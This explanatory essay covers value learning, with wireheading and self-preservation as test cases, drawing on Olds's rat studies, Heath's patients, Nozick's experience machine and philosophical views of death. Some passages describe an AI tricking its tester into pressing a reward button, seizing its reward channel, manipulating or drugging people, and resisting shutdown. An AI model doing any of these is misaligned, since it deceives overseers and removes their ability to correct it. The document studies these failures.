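# Wireheading and self-preservation as hard cases for learning human values

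## Learning what people value, and the two cases that test it

Value learning is a family of methods by which an AI system, called the learner, infers what people value from their behaviour, statements or feedback, and then acts on what it has inferred. Wireheading and self-preservation have become the usual tests of these methods. Wireheading is raising a feeling or measurement directly instead of bringing about what it should indicate. Self-preservation is acting to stay alive or, for a machine, to stay running and unmodified.

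The argument for having AI systems learn values is that hand-written goals work badly once a capable system pursues them. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) discusses Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a simple system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, then build an intelligent system that produces as much recognised happiness as it can. Soares argues that the easiest way to do that is to manufacture vast numbers of animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser. If the designer adds a rule that the emotions must come from real humans, the best remaining plan may be to drug them. If the designer also forbids drugs, the system turns to the next best plan, such as manipulating the pleasure centres of the brain. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw. Soares suggests an approach like the one engineers use to get a computer to recognise cats in a video. Nobody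 can write the rule for recognising a cat, but a system can learn it from labelled examples.

### Utility functions and reward signals

A learner that has to choose between outcomes can rate them with a utility function, the standard method, which gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shows that this works only if the preferences are not circular. In its example, someone prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. No three numbers fit those preferences, and anyone who acted on them would keep paying to travel around the same three cities. The numbers also represent how strongly one outcome is preferred to another, which matters when outcomes are uncertain. For each action, the learner multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds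 up the results, then takes the action with the highest total.

The post *resolving human values completely and adequately* supplies an everyday case. A person likes bacon and also wants to keep slim. Let B be 1 if the person always indulges and 0 if they never do, and let S, the score for slimness, run the other way. A utility function for this small world has the form

U = aB + bS

and all that the person values in it sits in the two weights. With a = 2 and b = 3, abstaining wins. With the weights swapped, bacon wins. Value learning at breakfast means finding a and b.

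A reward signal, unlike a utility function, is a number the system receives, during training or operation, as a measure of how well it is doing. Suppose the learner plans a person's breakfasts, and the person taps a score from one to five after each meal. The taps are the reward signal, while the utility function concerns breakfasts and waistlines. As long as the person taps honestly, the two move together, which makes them easy to confuse. But according to Soares, a sufficiently intelligent system that works only for the taps will stop behaving as intended once it gains control of the channel through which they arrive. Technical papers add to the confusion because they often use "reward function" for what is in effect a utility function, which is a rule for rating rather than a message the system receives. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* treats the two functions as interchangeable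 so long as both can depend on history.

### Evidence, and the human model behind it

The most obvious evidence of what a person values is what they do, such as taking the bacon on seven mornings out of ten. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner watches someone act and looks for a reward function that would explain their actions.

A learner can also show the person two outcomes and ask which is better, and developers train chatbots on comparisons of this kind. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out the assumption inside the method, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the ratings of two options, then

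probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two options with equal ratings are equally likely to be chosen, and the higher-rated option is chosen more often as the gap grows. The usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, that people choose well apart from random noise, leads to the same formula when there are two options. If someone chooses bacon on seven mornings out of ten, the formula puts bacon's rating about 0.85 above the alternative's.

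Then there is what the person says. Ours says, "I want to keep slim."

The person's breakfasts suggest that they value bacon more, while their statement suggests that they value slimness more. To weigh this evidence, the learner needs a human model, which is an assumption about how the person's preferences produce their behaviour, including their mistakes. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people err at random, and less often when more is at stake. A different model might assume that the person resolves every evening to abstain but gives in most mornings when they smell bacon frying. Under that model, the seven mornings with bacon are lapses and the three without it are successes, so the learner gives slimness the larger weight even though the breakfasts are the same.

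Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general the problem is. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns what the person wants into what the person does, so that p(R) is the observed behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that behaviour, because a planner can ignore R and produce that behaviour regardless.

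Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the learner can't solve this problem by preferring the simplest explanation, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and acts by rote. In another, the person wants to do each thing they do, and in a third, they always do what they like least. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also turns any sensible account of a person into its opposite, at about the same level of complexity. This part of the argument is less conclusive than the first, since how simple a description looks depends on the programming language that expresses it. More observation would not help, though, because the argument already assumes that the learner knows exactly what the person would do in each situation. The learner still needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, for instance about what counts as a mistake,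 and it can't get these from behavior alone. People do share many of these assumptions. In the discussion under the bacon post, its author points out that almost everyone agrees that people are less rational when drunk.

How much a learner can recover also depends on its model of the human. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who is still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before deciding that thrillers are best. If the learner assumes only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero over time, it can keep track of which option is best, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much better that option is than the others. If it assumes instead that the person chooses using estimates that converge on their true tastes, with a known amount of random noise,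 it can also infer the strength of each preference from how often the person chooses each option. A utility function requires these strengths, so whether the learner can reliably recover one depends on an assumption that the person's choices may not confirm.

The human model matters most for ambitious value learning, which aims to learn one explicit utility function that captures what humans care about, so that a system can maximise it and make the world better for people than they could have made it themselves. An imitator can copy a person's mistakes, but a system meant to do better than the person has to know which actions were mistakes. *What is ambitious value learning?* offers the idea only as a way to define the behaviour we would want from an AI system. It assumes unlimited computing power and data, including data from placing people in simulated worlds with false memories and watching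 what they do. A reader objected that someone with a different past is a different person with different values, so such trials could not yield one complete and consistent function. The author replied that anyone who believes this should doubt every scheme in which an AI maximises expected utility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions a more basic assumption, that preferences adequately represent human values at all.

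### Preferences about preferences

For value learning, a preference is a person's ranking of possible outcomes, with some measure of strength, and it differs from a choice. One reader of the bacon post suggested treating a preference as a set of probabilities of choosing each option, such as coffee at breakfast 70 percent of the time and tea 30 percent. The author rejected this, arguing that people are not fully rational and may not pick what they rank highest.

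A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have or to act on. The post distinguishes three statements that a cruder scheme would conflate: "I want to be thin", "I want to be fat" and "I don't want to care about my weight". In the formula above, the first makes b positive and the second makes it negative. The third is a meta-preference, and it pulls b towards zero. For every statement the person might accept, the post's learner therefore estimates how strongly they hold it, on a scale from 0 to 100, and how far it expresses approval or disapproval of other wishes, from −1 to 1. Indulgence counts as evidence of the wish for bacon. Sadness at gaining weight, shame at a lack of discipline, and steps the person takes in advance to keep bacon out of reach count as evidence of the wish to stay slim.

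*Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses meta-preferences differently, to limit what a system may do to a person, including how far it may shift their preferences or beliefs. Both uses rely on something like reflective endorsement, the approval a person would give to a preference after informed and unhurried thought. Nobody can observe this approval directly, so the learner has to estimate it, again using a human model.

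### Four situations under two names

The word "wirehead" spread through science fiction from around 1970, mainly through Larry Niven's stories, in which addicts run an electric current into the brain's pleasure centre. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, traces it further back, to the rats that pressed levers to stimulate their own brains in James Olds and Peter Milner's laboratory in the 1950s. Writers on AI then applied the word to machines in two senses, both recorded by the explanatory site AISafety.info. In one, an AI sets its own reward to the maximum. In the other, an AI with the goal of making humans happy pumps them full of heroin. Self-preservation also has two senses, so there are four situations to keep apart.

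| Situation | What happens | What is in question |
|---|---|---|
| The person's pleasure | Something stimulates the person's good feelings directly | Does the person value the feeling, or what usually causes it? |
| The person's death | The person's life ends, or someone prolongs it | Does the person value staying alive, and on what terms? |
| The learner's reward | The learner raises its reward signal without doing the task | Does the learner's goal concern the signal or the world? |
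| The learner's shutdown | People try to switch the learner off or modify it | Do the learner's goals give it a reason to resist? |

Much of the confusion in the literature comes from mixing up questions about the person with questions about the learner. The person's pleasure and death raise questions about what someone values, while the learner's reward and shutdown raise questions about how someone built a machine. Knowing that a person would refuse an electrode doesn't help predict whether a system will leave its own reward signal alone. Yampolskiy warns that nobody has found a way to make a computer feel pleasure or pain in the human sense, though he finds it tempting to equate a machine's pursuit of reward with pleasure-seeking. The same confusion arises with death. Taylor (2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's view that a sufficiently capable system will prefer to go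 on existing because that helps it succeed at its task, not for the sake of existing. People may well want to live for its own sake, so an argument about why one seeks to survive does not apply to the other.

Wireheading is hard to define even when it concerns only the learner's reward. *Defining AI wireheading* finds the term fairly clear for humans, where it means artificial stimulation in place of genuine experience, but unclear for an AI. Armstrong argues in a separate post that wireheading is not a natural category and can be defined only relative to an intended goal. In his example, an AI gets reward whenever a human tester presses a button to show that it is behaving well, and it tricks the tester into pressing the button. If the designers had wanted button presses for their own sake, the AI would be doing its job well. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*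 describes the difficulty in terms of a message and what it refers to. An agent that receives a large reward may conclude that sending the reward was itself what pleased people, and no observation can prove it wrong.

One act can also raise two separate questions. Yampolskiy describes machines that collect reward for human happiness without doing anything difficult, by making humanity perfectly content with the universe as it is. We can ask whether the people would endorse their contentment, and also whether the machines did their task.

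### Why these two became the tests

Unlike a film recommender, a full utility function has to rate permanent bliss and death, because it gives every outcome a number, and a system capable enough to maximise it might be able to bring either about.

The different kinds of evidence about what someone wants for breakfast disagree only mildly, but with wireheading they can contradict each other. Yampolskiy counts nicotine and heroin among the classic human forms of wireheading, and a smoker may buy cigarettes every day, say they mean to stop, and on reflection wish they had never wanted one. Evidence about self-preservation can conflict too. Someone may speak calmly about dying a natural death and still jump out of the way of a car. The learner then has to decide whether the jump expresses a value, a reflex, or a fear the person would rather not have.

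If the weights in the bacon formula are wrong, someone gains a few kilos, but a learned utility that overrates stimulated pleasure could lead a capable system to wirehead everyone it can reach. One that misjudges death could end lives that people wanted or prolong lives that they did not. A blanket ban on wireheading is not obviously safe either, since Yampolskiy notes that some have argued it benefits people with depression. Ordinary experience is little help, because nobody has lived both a life of permanent artificial bliss and an ordinary one and compared them, and nobody can rate death afterwards. The learner has to extrapolate from everyday choices such as breakfast, using a model of humans that may hold only for those choices.

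A learner can also change a person's preferences while trying to learn them. The bacon post adds the option of liposuction, which would let the person eat the bacon and stay slim, and supposes that they have never given it much thought. If the description opens with "lazy people can cheat by", the person opposes it. If it opens with "efficient people can optimise by", they favour it. The learner's choice of wording therefore determines the preference it records. *Constructive Alignment* treats this as normal for such systems, which estimate a person's well-being from behaviour, feedback and language while their own actions shape the preferences and beliefs behind that evidence. Wireheading is a stronger way to change preferences than wording, since the stimulation may itself make the person want more of it and approve of wanting it. A person who has died can give no more feedback, so they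 can't correct a learner that misjudged their wishes.

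## What people want from artificial pleasure

A learner would have some direct evidence about whether people want to be wireheaded, but that evidence seems to conflict. Rats and a small number of people have had the means to stimulate their own brains, and they tended to do so. Philosophers have asked many more people whether they would enter a machine that gives them whatever experiences they like, and most said they would not.

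### Rats at the lever

James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, discovered by accident that a rat would seek out electrical stimulation of its brain. They had aimed an electrode at the rat's midbrain but missed, and the rat kept returning to the corner of its box where they had given it mild shocks through the electrode. In a 1956 account reproduced on HedWeb's *James Olds*, Olds wrote that they first took this for curiosity, but gave up that idea once they could steer the rat to almost any spot by rewarding each step with a small shock. They also put a rat that had not eaten for 24 hours in a T-shaped maze with mash at both ends. It stopped halfway down one arm, where the current came on, and never reached the food.

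The formal experiment, which Olds and Milner (1954) published as *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, used 15 male rats. Each could press a lever to send a current into its brain, and the electrode's location varied between rats. Each day, the current was on for three hours and then off for half an hour. The experimenters divided this time into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat pressed the lever. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* gives the results by site. The four rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, pressed the lever in 75 to 92 percent of the intervals when the current was on and in 6 to 21 percent when it was off. Two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate seem to have found the current unpleasant. They never pressed the lever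 while the current was on, but did so in 21 to 31 percent of the intervals once it was off.

One press in half a minute counted as much as thirty, so these percentages measure persistence rather than speed. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958), a later review, reports how often rats stepped on a pedal. A rat that got no reward stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour and at most five times an hour after that. With a rewarding current, the rate rose to 200 an hour or more, reaching about 5,000 with an electrode in the posterior hypothalamus and as many as 7,000 at one site in the tegmentum. Of 76 electrodes that the experimenters spread through the middle and front of the brain, 36 made rats seek the current, 11 made them avoid it, and the rest had no effect on motivation.

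Olds also tested whether the rats wanted the current or had only developed a compulsion in a small box. He put the pedal at the far end of a maze. On the first day, rats took more than 100 seconds to complete their first run. By the fourth day, their first run took 12 seconds, even though they had not yet felt any current that day. In another test, a rat had to cross a grid that shocked its feet to get from one lever to the next. Well-fed rats endured far more painful shocks for the brain current than rats that had not eaten for a day would endure for food.

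Later writers have made the story more dramatic. Yampolskiy, for example, describes rats that stimulated themselves without rest, lost all interest in food, water, sleep and sex, and died early. Olds's review reports more mixed results. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then started again at the same rate. But rats with electrodes further forward seemed to become satiated. One with an electrode in the septal area pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had the pedal for one hour or all 24. A learner that saw only the one-hour sessions would have concluded that this rat could never get enough.

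### People with electrodes

The human cases come mostly from one psychiatrist, Robert Heath of Tulane University. In 1963 Heath's group published an experiment on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures. He stimulated himself with a lever and a button, and the researchers kept changing which electrode each one controlled and how strong the current was. The article *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* uses the experiment as its clear example of mind control.

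Heath's best-known patient was a 24-year-old man recorded as B-19. Heath was treating him for depression and also trying to rid him of his attraction to men. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, B-19 pressed his button some 1,500 times in one three-hour session, about once every seven seconds. Heath reported that B-19 felt pleasure, alertness and warmth from the current and protested vigorously when the session ended.

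The 1,500 presses suggest that B-19 valued the stimulation, but also that no single press gave him what he was after. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, told the BBC for *The science of addiction* that the current made B-19 intensely sexually aroused, and the article adds that B-19 felt a compulsion to masturbate. In 1964 Heath described varying degrees of sexual arousal in 54 patients whose septal region his team had stimulated. *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* reports that none of them reached orgasm, and notes a disagreement over whether such stimulation gives pleasure or only a craving for more. *The Neuroscience of Pleasure* interprets the transcripts as showing that most patients wanted the current without enjoying it and that some felt an unpleasant nervousness, though in a few cases the pleasure was real.

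More recent cases add to those exceptions. In *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation*, electrical stimulation of the amygdala made two people euphoric. One laughed and said he "could do this all day" while he pictured himself floating over places from his childhood. The other said he was the happiest he had been since the monitoring session began. Patients who receive deep brain stimulation as a treatment have had longer highs. Of the 18 people interviewed for *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, seven had a couple of days of unusually high spirits after a change of settings. Most of them enjoyed it and wished it had lasted longer, though two found it a bit too much.

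These cases are too weak a basis for a theory of human values, because the patients were ill, the doctors chose the stimulation sites and currents, and Heath, who hoped the treatment would work, wrote the reports of the older cases. They do show that electrical stimulation can feel good to some people, and that the number of presses is a poor guide to whether it does.

### Wanting without liking

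Berridge's laboratory arrived at an explanation of how that could happen. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recall that in the 1980s most researchers thought the brain chemical dopamine produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Berridge wanted a measure of pleasure that did not depend on what an animal pursued, so he used facial expressions. Rats lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, much as human babies do. If dopamine produced the pleasure, drugs that block it should have reduced the lip-licking, but they did not. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions still licked their lips when someone put sugar solution in their mouths, although they never ate, drank or sought any other reward on their own. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food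 but did not make them lick their lips more.

Robinson and Berridge call the pull towards a reward "wanting" and the pleasure of getting it "liking". They put "wanting" in quotation marks because it need not be conscious. These can vary separately in people. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, rate the taste of chocolate and vanilla milkshakes as highly as other people do. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that when a drug raises dopamine in healthy people, the size of the increase predicts how much they want more of the drug far better than it predicts how much they like it.

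One experiment with cocaine users should worry anyone who plans to learn values from behaviour. The users could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too low to cause any feeling or any measurable change in heart rate or blood pressure. They said that both buttons were worthless and delivered salt water, but they still pressed the cocaine button more. When asked, they often insisted that they had tried the two equally. Their behaviour showed a preference that brought them no pleasure and that they did not know they had.

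In 2020, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge made rats seek out an object that hurt them, as described in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment to find out which brain cells were responsible. They altered neurons in the rats' amygdala so that laser light would activate them, and switched the laser on whenever a rat came within two centimetres of an electrified rod. Untreated rats touched the rod about three times on the first day and less than once, on average, by the third, and many kicked bedding over it. Rats in which the laser activated the right kind of neuron took about 14 shocks a day and climbed over a barrier to reach the rod. When the laser was off, they touched the rod less than 15 percent as often.

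Some of these rats would not work for the laser by itself, but they sought out the rod nearly as often as the rats that would. This is evidence against the idea that the laser simply felt good enough to make up for the pain. The experiment does not show whether the rats wanted the shock or only the rod that delivered it.

This may also apply to people. Berridge and Kringelbach (2008), in *Affective neuroscience of pleasure*, hold that humans and other animals largely share the brain circuits for pleasure. But a rat's lip-licking is an indirect sign of what it feels, and Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that some prominent addiction researchers still link low dopamine with dulled pleasure. People also don't always pursue drugs out of "wanting" without "liking". Robinson and Berridge say that 25 to 40 percent of people who try heroin become addicted, and they accept that many others take drugs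 for pleasure, company or relief from distress.

Each rival theory of addiction would give a learner a different model of humans. If addicts take a drug mainly to escape withdrawal, the learner should conclude that they value relief, which it could offer by other means. If they take it out of habit, the learner should conclude very little about what they value. On Robinson and Berridge's theory, repeated use makes the dopamine system more sensitive in vulnerable people, so cues such as a familiar room or a needle set off bursts of desire for months or years after the last dose, even if they no longer enjoy the drug.

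A person can feel real pleasure and still not approve of it. The two patients who found their high spirits a bit too much were presumably not in pain. A learner therefore has to track separately how hard someone pursues the stimulation (which the lever measures), how it feels to them, and whether they would endorse it on reflection.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines an "experience machine" that neuroscientists could use to give someone any experiences they like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. The person would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain, believing it was all really happening. Nozick uses this thought experiment to argue against the view that only experience matters.

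1. The machine would give a person better experiences over a lifetime than ordinary life would.
2. If the quality of their experiences were all that mattered to people, they would have no reason to refuse it.
3. People who think it over do refuse, and not because of some practical worry about the machine.
4. So something besides experience matters to them.

Nozick suggests that people want more than pleasure. They want to do certain things, not just feel as if they are doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and it is hard to call someone floating in a tank brave or kind. They also want contact with a reality that humans did not make up.

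Tomasik (2014) puts a similar explanation in terms of utility functions, with a machine that would make you believe that you, your family and the world were all perfectly happy. A parent's utility function might be

U = my happiness + 0.5 × first child's happiness + 0.5 × second child's happiness

Suppose everyone in the family is at 6 out of 10, so U is 12. The machine would raise the parent to 10, but the neglected children would drop to 1 each and U would fall to 11, so the parent declines. Inside the machine, the same parent would believe that all three were at 10 and that U was 20. Tomasik argues that people judge the offer by what they believe and care about now, not by what they would believe afterwards.

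This explains many refusals, but it does not establish Nozick's conclusion. Nozick lets everyone else plug in too, so the parent no longer has to worry about the children. With all three at 10, this parent's U really is 20, and the parent should accept. Anyone who still refuses must have another term in their utility function, such as one for reality or achievement, and Nozick's argument depends on many people having such a term.

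The usual report is that most people say they would refuse a machine that gave them artificial pleasure, and Lukeprog made this the title of a post, *Most people say they wouldn't choose the pleasure machine*. Philosophers have found that the answer depends heavily on how they ask. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard told students to imagine that they were already in such a machine by mistake, and asked whether they wanted to leave. When the life waiting outside was that of a prisoner, close to nine in ten chose to stay. When it was that of a rich artist in Monaco, or when they were told only that it was unlike the life they knew, they split about evenly. If people cared most about contact with reality, far more of them should have chosen to leave. De Brigard attributes the results to status quo bias, a preference for whatever one already has.

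In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers found that more than four in five people refused something close to Nozick's original offer. Many gave reasons that the scenario rules out, such as the fear that the machine would break down. Weijers then asked what would be best for a stranger who had already spent about half of their life in a machine, which reduces the influence of familiarity and of the respondent's own fears. A slight majority chose the machine. In *Nozick's Experience Machine: An Empirical Study* (2018), Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that fewer than a third of their respondents would plug into the machine, but about half would take a pill that had a similar effect on their experiences.

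These results weaken the third premise more than the conclusion. Some of the refusals Nozick relied on were reactions to tanks, wires and upheaval. But even in the versions that favour the machine, a large minority still choose reality, though nobody has promised them more pleasure for doing so. The same person might turn down the machine, take the pill, and choose to stay in the machine if they woke up already inside it. A learner would have to decide which of those answers reflect the person's values and which reflect a dislike of incidental details such as needles.

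### The case for pleasure

A hedonist, who holds that pleasure is the only thing good for a person in itself, can take some comfort from the surveys and can also use Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking. If the two can differ, people may be poor at wanting what they would most enjoy. Refusing the machine shows that they do not want it, but does not prove that it would be bad for them, just as 1,500 presses did not prove that the electrode was good for B-19.

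Yampolskiy also quotes an anonymous author who makes a practical argument for wireheading. This author thinks wireheads might be more active and productive than other people, because pleasure and motivation are closely linked, so even someone who saw no value in happiness could find wireheading useful. Olds's rats give little support to this idea, since they were motivated to press the pedal. Yampolskiy also points out that people object to wireheading partly because those who go straight for the reward stop contributing to society. That objection would be much weaker if machines could supply almost unlimited wealth. Another writer Yampolskiy quotes would still object, because a civilisation of blissful wireheads would have no art, love or science.

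The hedonist's argument, though, is about what is good for people, while value learning is about what they value. Someone who understands the offer, has thought it over carefully and still refuses values something other than pleasure, even if the hedonist is right that refusing is a mistake. Some people say yes to the machine in every version, and the same reasoning applies to them. A learner working for one of them would need a good reason to let most people's refusal override that person's choice.

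### One lever, three people

Better evidence alone would not solve the problem, as the division of behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which Armstrong and Mindermann use, shows. If a person in a room with a pleasure lever presses it at every opportunity, at least three descriptions fit that behaviour.

| Description | Value of pressing | Value of leaving | How the person chooses | What a learner would do |
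|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loves the lever | 1 | 0 | Takes the best option | Keep it working |
| Hates the lever | −1 | 0 | Takes the worst option | Take it away |
| Has no preferences | 0 | 0 | Presses regardless | Anything at all |

Nobody would believe that the second or third description was true of a friend, but each predicts every press as accurately as the first, so the presses are not evidence against either one.

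Looking at what else the person does doesn't settle which description is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann let a reward function give a separate value to every action in every situation. Suppose that in the evening, away from the lever, the person pays a neighbour to lock the room. This seems to show that they would like to stop, but both descriptions can be extended to fit it. In the first, the person loves pressing the lever when it is within reach and loves paying the neighbour when it is not. In the second, they hate both actions and do them anyway. What the person says about the lever is also something they do, so both descriptions can be extended to cover that too.

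The lever example also shows why a preference for simple descriptions fails. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A full description of a person, made up of a reward function and a planner, determines what the person will do, so it can't be much shorter than a plain list of the person's behaviour. The three descriptions in the table add little to that list, so they are all close to the shortest possible length. The first consists of the list, a value of 1 for whatever is on it and 0 for everything else, and an instruction to pick the highest value. The second needs two more minus signs. The third needs only the list and an instruction to ignore values.

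A sensible description would be longer. For example, the person might enjoy the first few presses, stop enjoying them, keep pressing because the sight of the lever sets off a craving, and wish to be rid of that craving. An exact description would have to specify how strong the craving is, how fast it fades outside the room, and how much pleasure is left by the hundredth press. None of that is in the list of presses. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about anchoring, the bias by which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes what they will pay for goods. It is easy to know that the bias exists and much harder to state why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this part of their argument as a conjecture because a proof would need a formal definition of a sensible description, and finding one would nearly solve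 the problem.

A learner can't eliminate the risk by being cautious either. The person loses 1 on the scale in the table if the learner keeps a lever they hate or removes one they love. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to one half in both cases. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier theorem which implies that, if a learner can't rule out any reward function, no policy guarantees a loss smaller than half the worst possible loss.

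### What would tell them apart

The most obvious normative assumption is that people mostly act to get what they want. This rules out the explanation that the person hates the lever and always chooses badly and, if the learner also assumes that people want something, the explanation that the person has no preferences. By itself, though, the assumption would lead the learner to conclude that the person wants to press the lever. If someone presses on 99 opportunities out of 100, the Bradley–Terry formula that put bacon 0.85 above its alternative puts pressing about 4.6 above leaving. But craving is not a random slip, and Armstrong and Mindermann warn that repeated mistakes of the same kind mislead any method that expects only noise.

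A second possible assumption is that an outcome has about the same value to a person wherever they are. In that case, they cannot value both pressing the lever and having the door locked, so one of the two choices must be a mistake. To tell which, the learner needs a further assumption, for instance that choices made calmly and in advance reveal more than choices made beside the lever. Robinson and Berridge's work makes that plausible in cases of addiction, because it describes a desire that grows stronger near its cue and can persist when the person no longer expects to enjoy the drug. But no brain scan can establish that acting on this stronger desire is the mistake. The person might be showing what they value when they press the lever, and only be anxious in the evening. A hedonist would instead assume that pleasure counts in its own right, and would keep the lever if the hundredth press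 still felt good, whatever the person had arranged with the neighbour.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare the difficulty to David Hume's argument that we can't derive how things ought to be from a description of how they are. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, yet people judge each other's cravings and lapses every day, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a learner could work out the rest from a small set of the assumptions people share and enough data.

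The agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study they cite, people disagreed about which choice in a well-known gambling puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values, so asking the person at the lever which of their choices were mistakes would not settle which ones were. Most people would probably agree about the cocaine users who pressed for a dose they could not feel, but they are much less likely to agree about someone who enjoys every press, has thought it over, and wants to stay.

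## What people want about their own death

Armstrong's post *Humans are not agents* describes a person who doesn't want to live past a hundred. But every year they want to be alive the following year, and this will predictably never change. Together, the yearly wishes amount to a wish to live forever. By the person's hundredth birthday, a learner that serves them has to choose which wish to satisfy.

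Someone who says "I don't want to live past a hundred" may still want to keep living when they reach ninety-nine. If they only meant "I don't want to spend years frail and confused", good health at ninety-nine would cancel the first wish, and the learner could find this out by asking. But someone might keep to the limit even if promised good health. Someone else might change their mind with age, which leaves open whether the learner should serve the younger self who set the limit or the older self who wants to break it.

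The learner could ask for a meta-preference about which of the two wishes the person wants to take priority. Armstrong replies that people often have no settled view on such a question, and that how someone asks it can create one. In his example, the person must meet one of two philosophers, one who advises people to follow their long-term preferences and one who advises them to attend to their short-term ones. The person argues with whichever philosopher they meet first, adopts his advice and never abandons it, whoever they meet afterwards. Anyone who controls the order of the meetings can therefore determine whether the person will want to die at a hundred.

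More observation would not help. A learner that had watched the person for decades might predict that meeting Long would lead them to want to stop at a hundred and that meeting Kurtz would lead them to want to go on. Both predictions are true, and there is nothing more to know about what the person would want. The learner still has to decide which meeting to bring about, and it can't stay neutral, because in the example the person has to meet someone. It could give each wish a weight and act on the total, but it would need a reason for choosing those weights.

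### Survival as an end and as a means

The choice would be easier if the learner knew why the person wanted to live. Epicurus argued that death cannot harm us because it is never present while we exist. A learner that accepted this would count pain and fear against an outcome, but not death. Thomas Nagel replied in "Death" (1970) that death is bad because it deprives people of the good things they would otherwise have had. He compared it to a brain injury that leaves an intelligent adult as contented as a well-fed infant. Most of us would still call the injury a misfortune because of the life the patient has lost. Nagel thought conscious life was worth having even when it contained more bad than good. He saw no such value in bare bodily survival, and he expected almost everyone to be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma from which they would die, without waking, in twenty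 years.

If Nagel is right, the value of another year depends on what the person would do and experience in it. Bernard Williams distinguished between conditional desires, which people have only if they expect to go on living, and categorical desires, which give them a reason to stay alive. Greene (2017), in *Value in Very Long Lives*, uses a dental procedure as an example of the first kind. Someone who expects to go on living may want the procedure, but nobody stays alive in order to have it. Categorical desires include wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up.

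Williams also thought that categorical desires would eventually run out. His example was Elina Makropulos, the 342-year-old woman in a play by Karel Čapek who is tired of everything. He argued that only a finite range of experiences suits any one character, so someone who lived long enough and stayed the same person would exhaust them. Greene answers that experiences become stale only because we remember them. People whose memories faded as ours do could return to an old pleasure after a few centuries and find it new. Nagel could not imagine becoming bored with life and wondered whether Williams was just more easily bored.

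This disagreement affects how a learner should treat the limit of a hundred years. Someone who says "I don't want to live past a hundred" may expect to be bored by then, or may think a life should have a certain shape. The expectation of boredom is a forecast and could be wrong, whereas better information about boredom will not change a limit based on the shape of a life.

Some of the desire to live may not depend on reasons. MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, distinguishes a "raw desire" to live from an interest in living, which requires reasons. At eighty-five, MacLean's mother, who had Alzheimer's disease, exercised, ate carefully and took her medicine every day. She dismissed as irrelevant any plans MacLean mentioned that were more than six months away. Almost any learner would infer from her behaviour that she valued a long life, though she had no interest in being alive in a few years'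 time. MacLean adds that the raw desire does not shrink as people live longer, and that it can outlast every reason for living.

### Mistaking the means for the end

A learner that watches someone choose survival therefore has to work out how far they chose it for its own sake. Common methods of learning from human choices are bad at this. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or she may dislike it but eat them for her health. A helpful assistant would cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

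They then use a world with only three states to show how much damage a small error of this kind can do. The learner starts in a common state worth 0, where it usually waits a long time before it can move on. Next comes a stepping stone, where it loses 1 per step, and then a large prize, after which it returns to the start. If the wait averages 100 steps and the prize is worth 1,000, a learner that keeps moving gains 999 every 102 steps, or about 9.8 per step. A learner that stops on the stepping stone loses 1 per step, the worst possible result.

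Suppose the learned reward function assigns 50 to the stepping stone, a twentieth of the prize, because people usually seemed pleased to reach it. Under that function, staying there earns 50 per step and moving on earns only about 10.3, so the learner stays there permanently.

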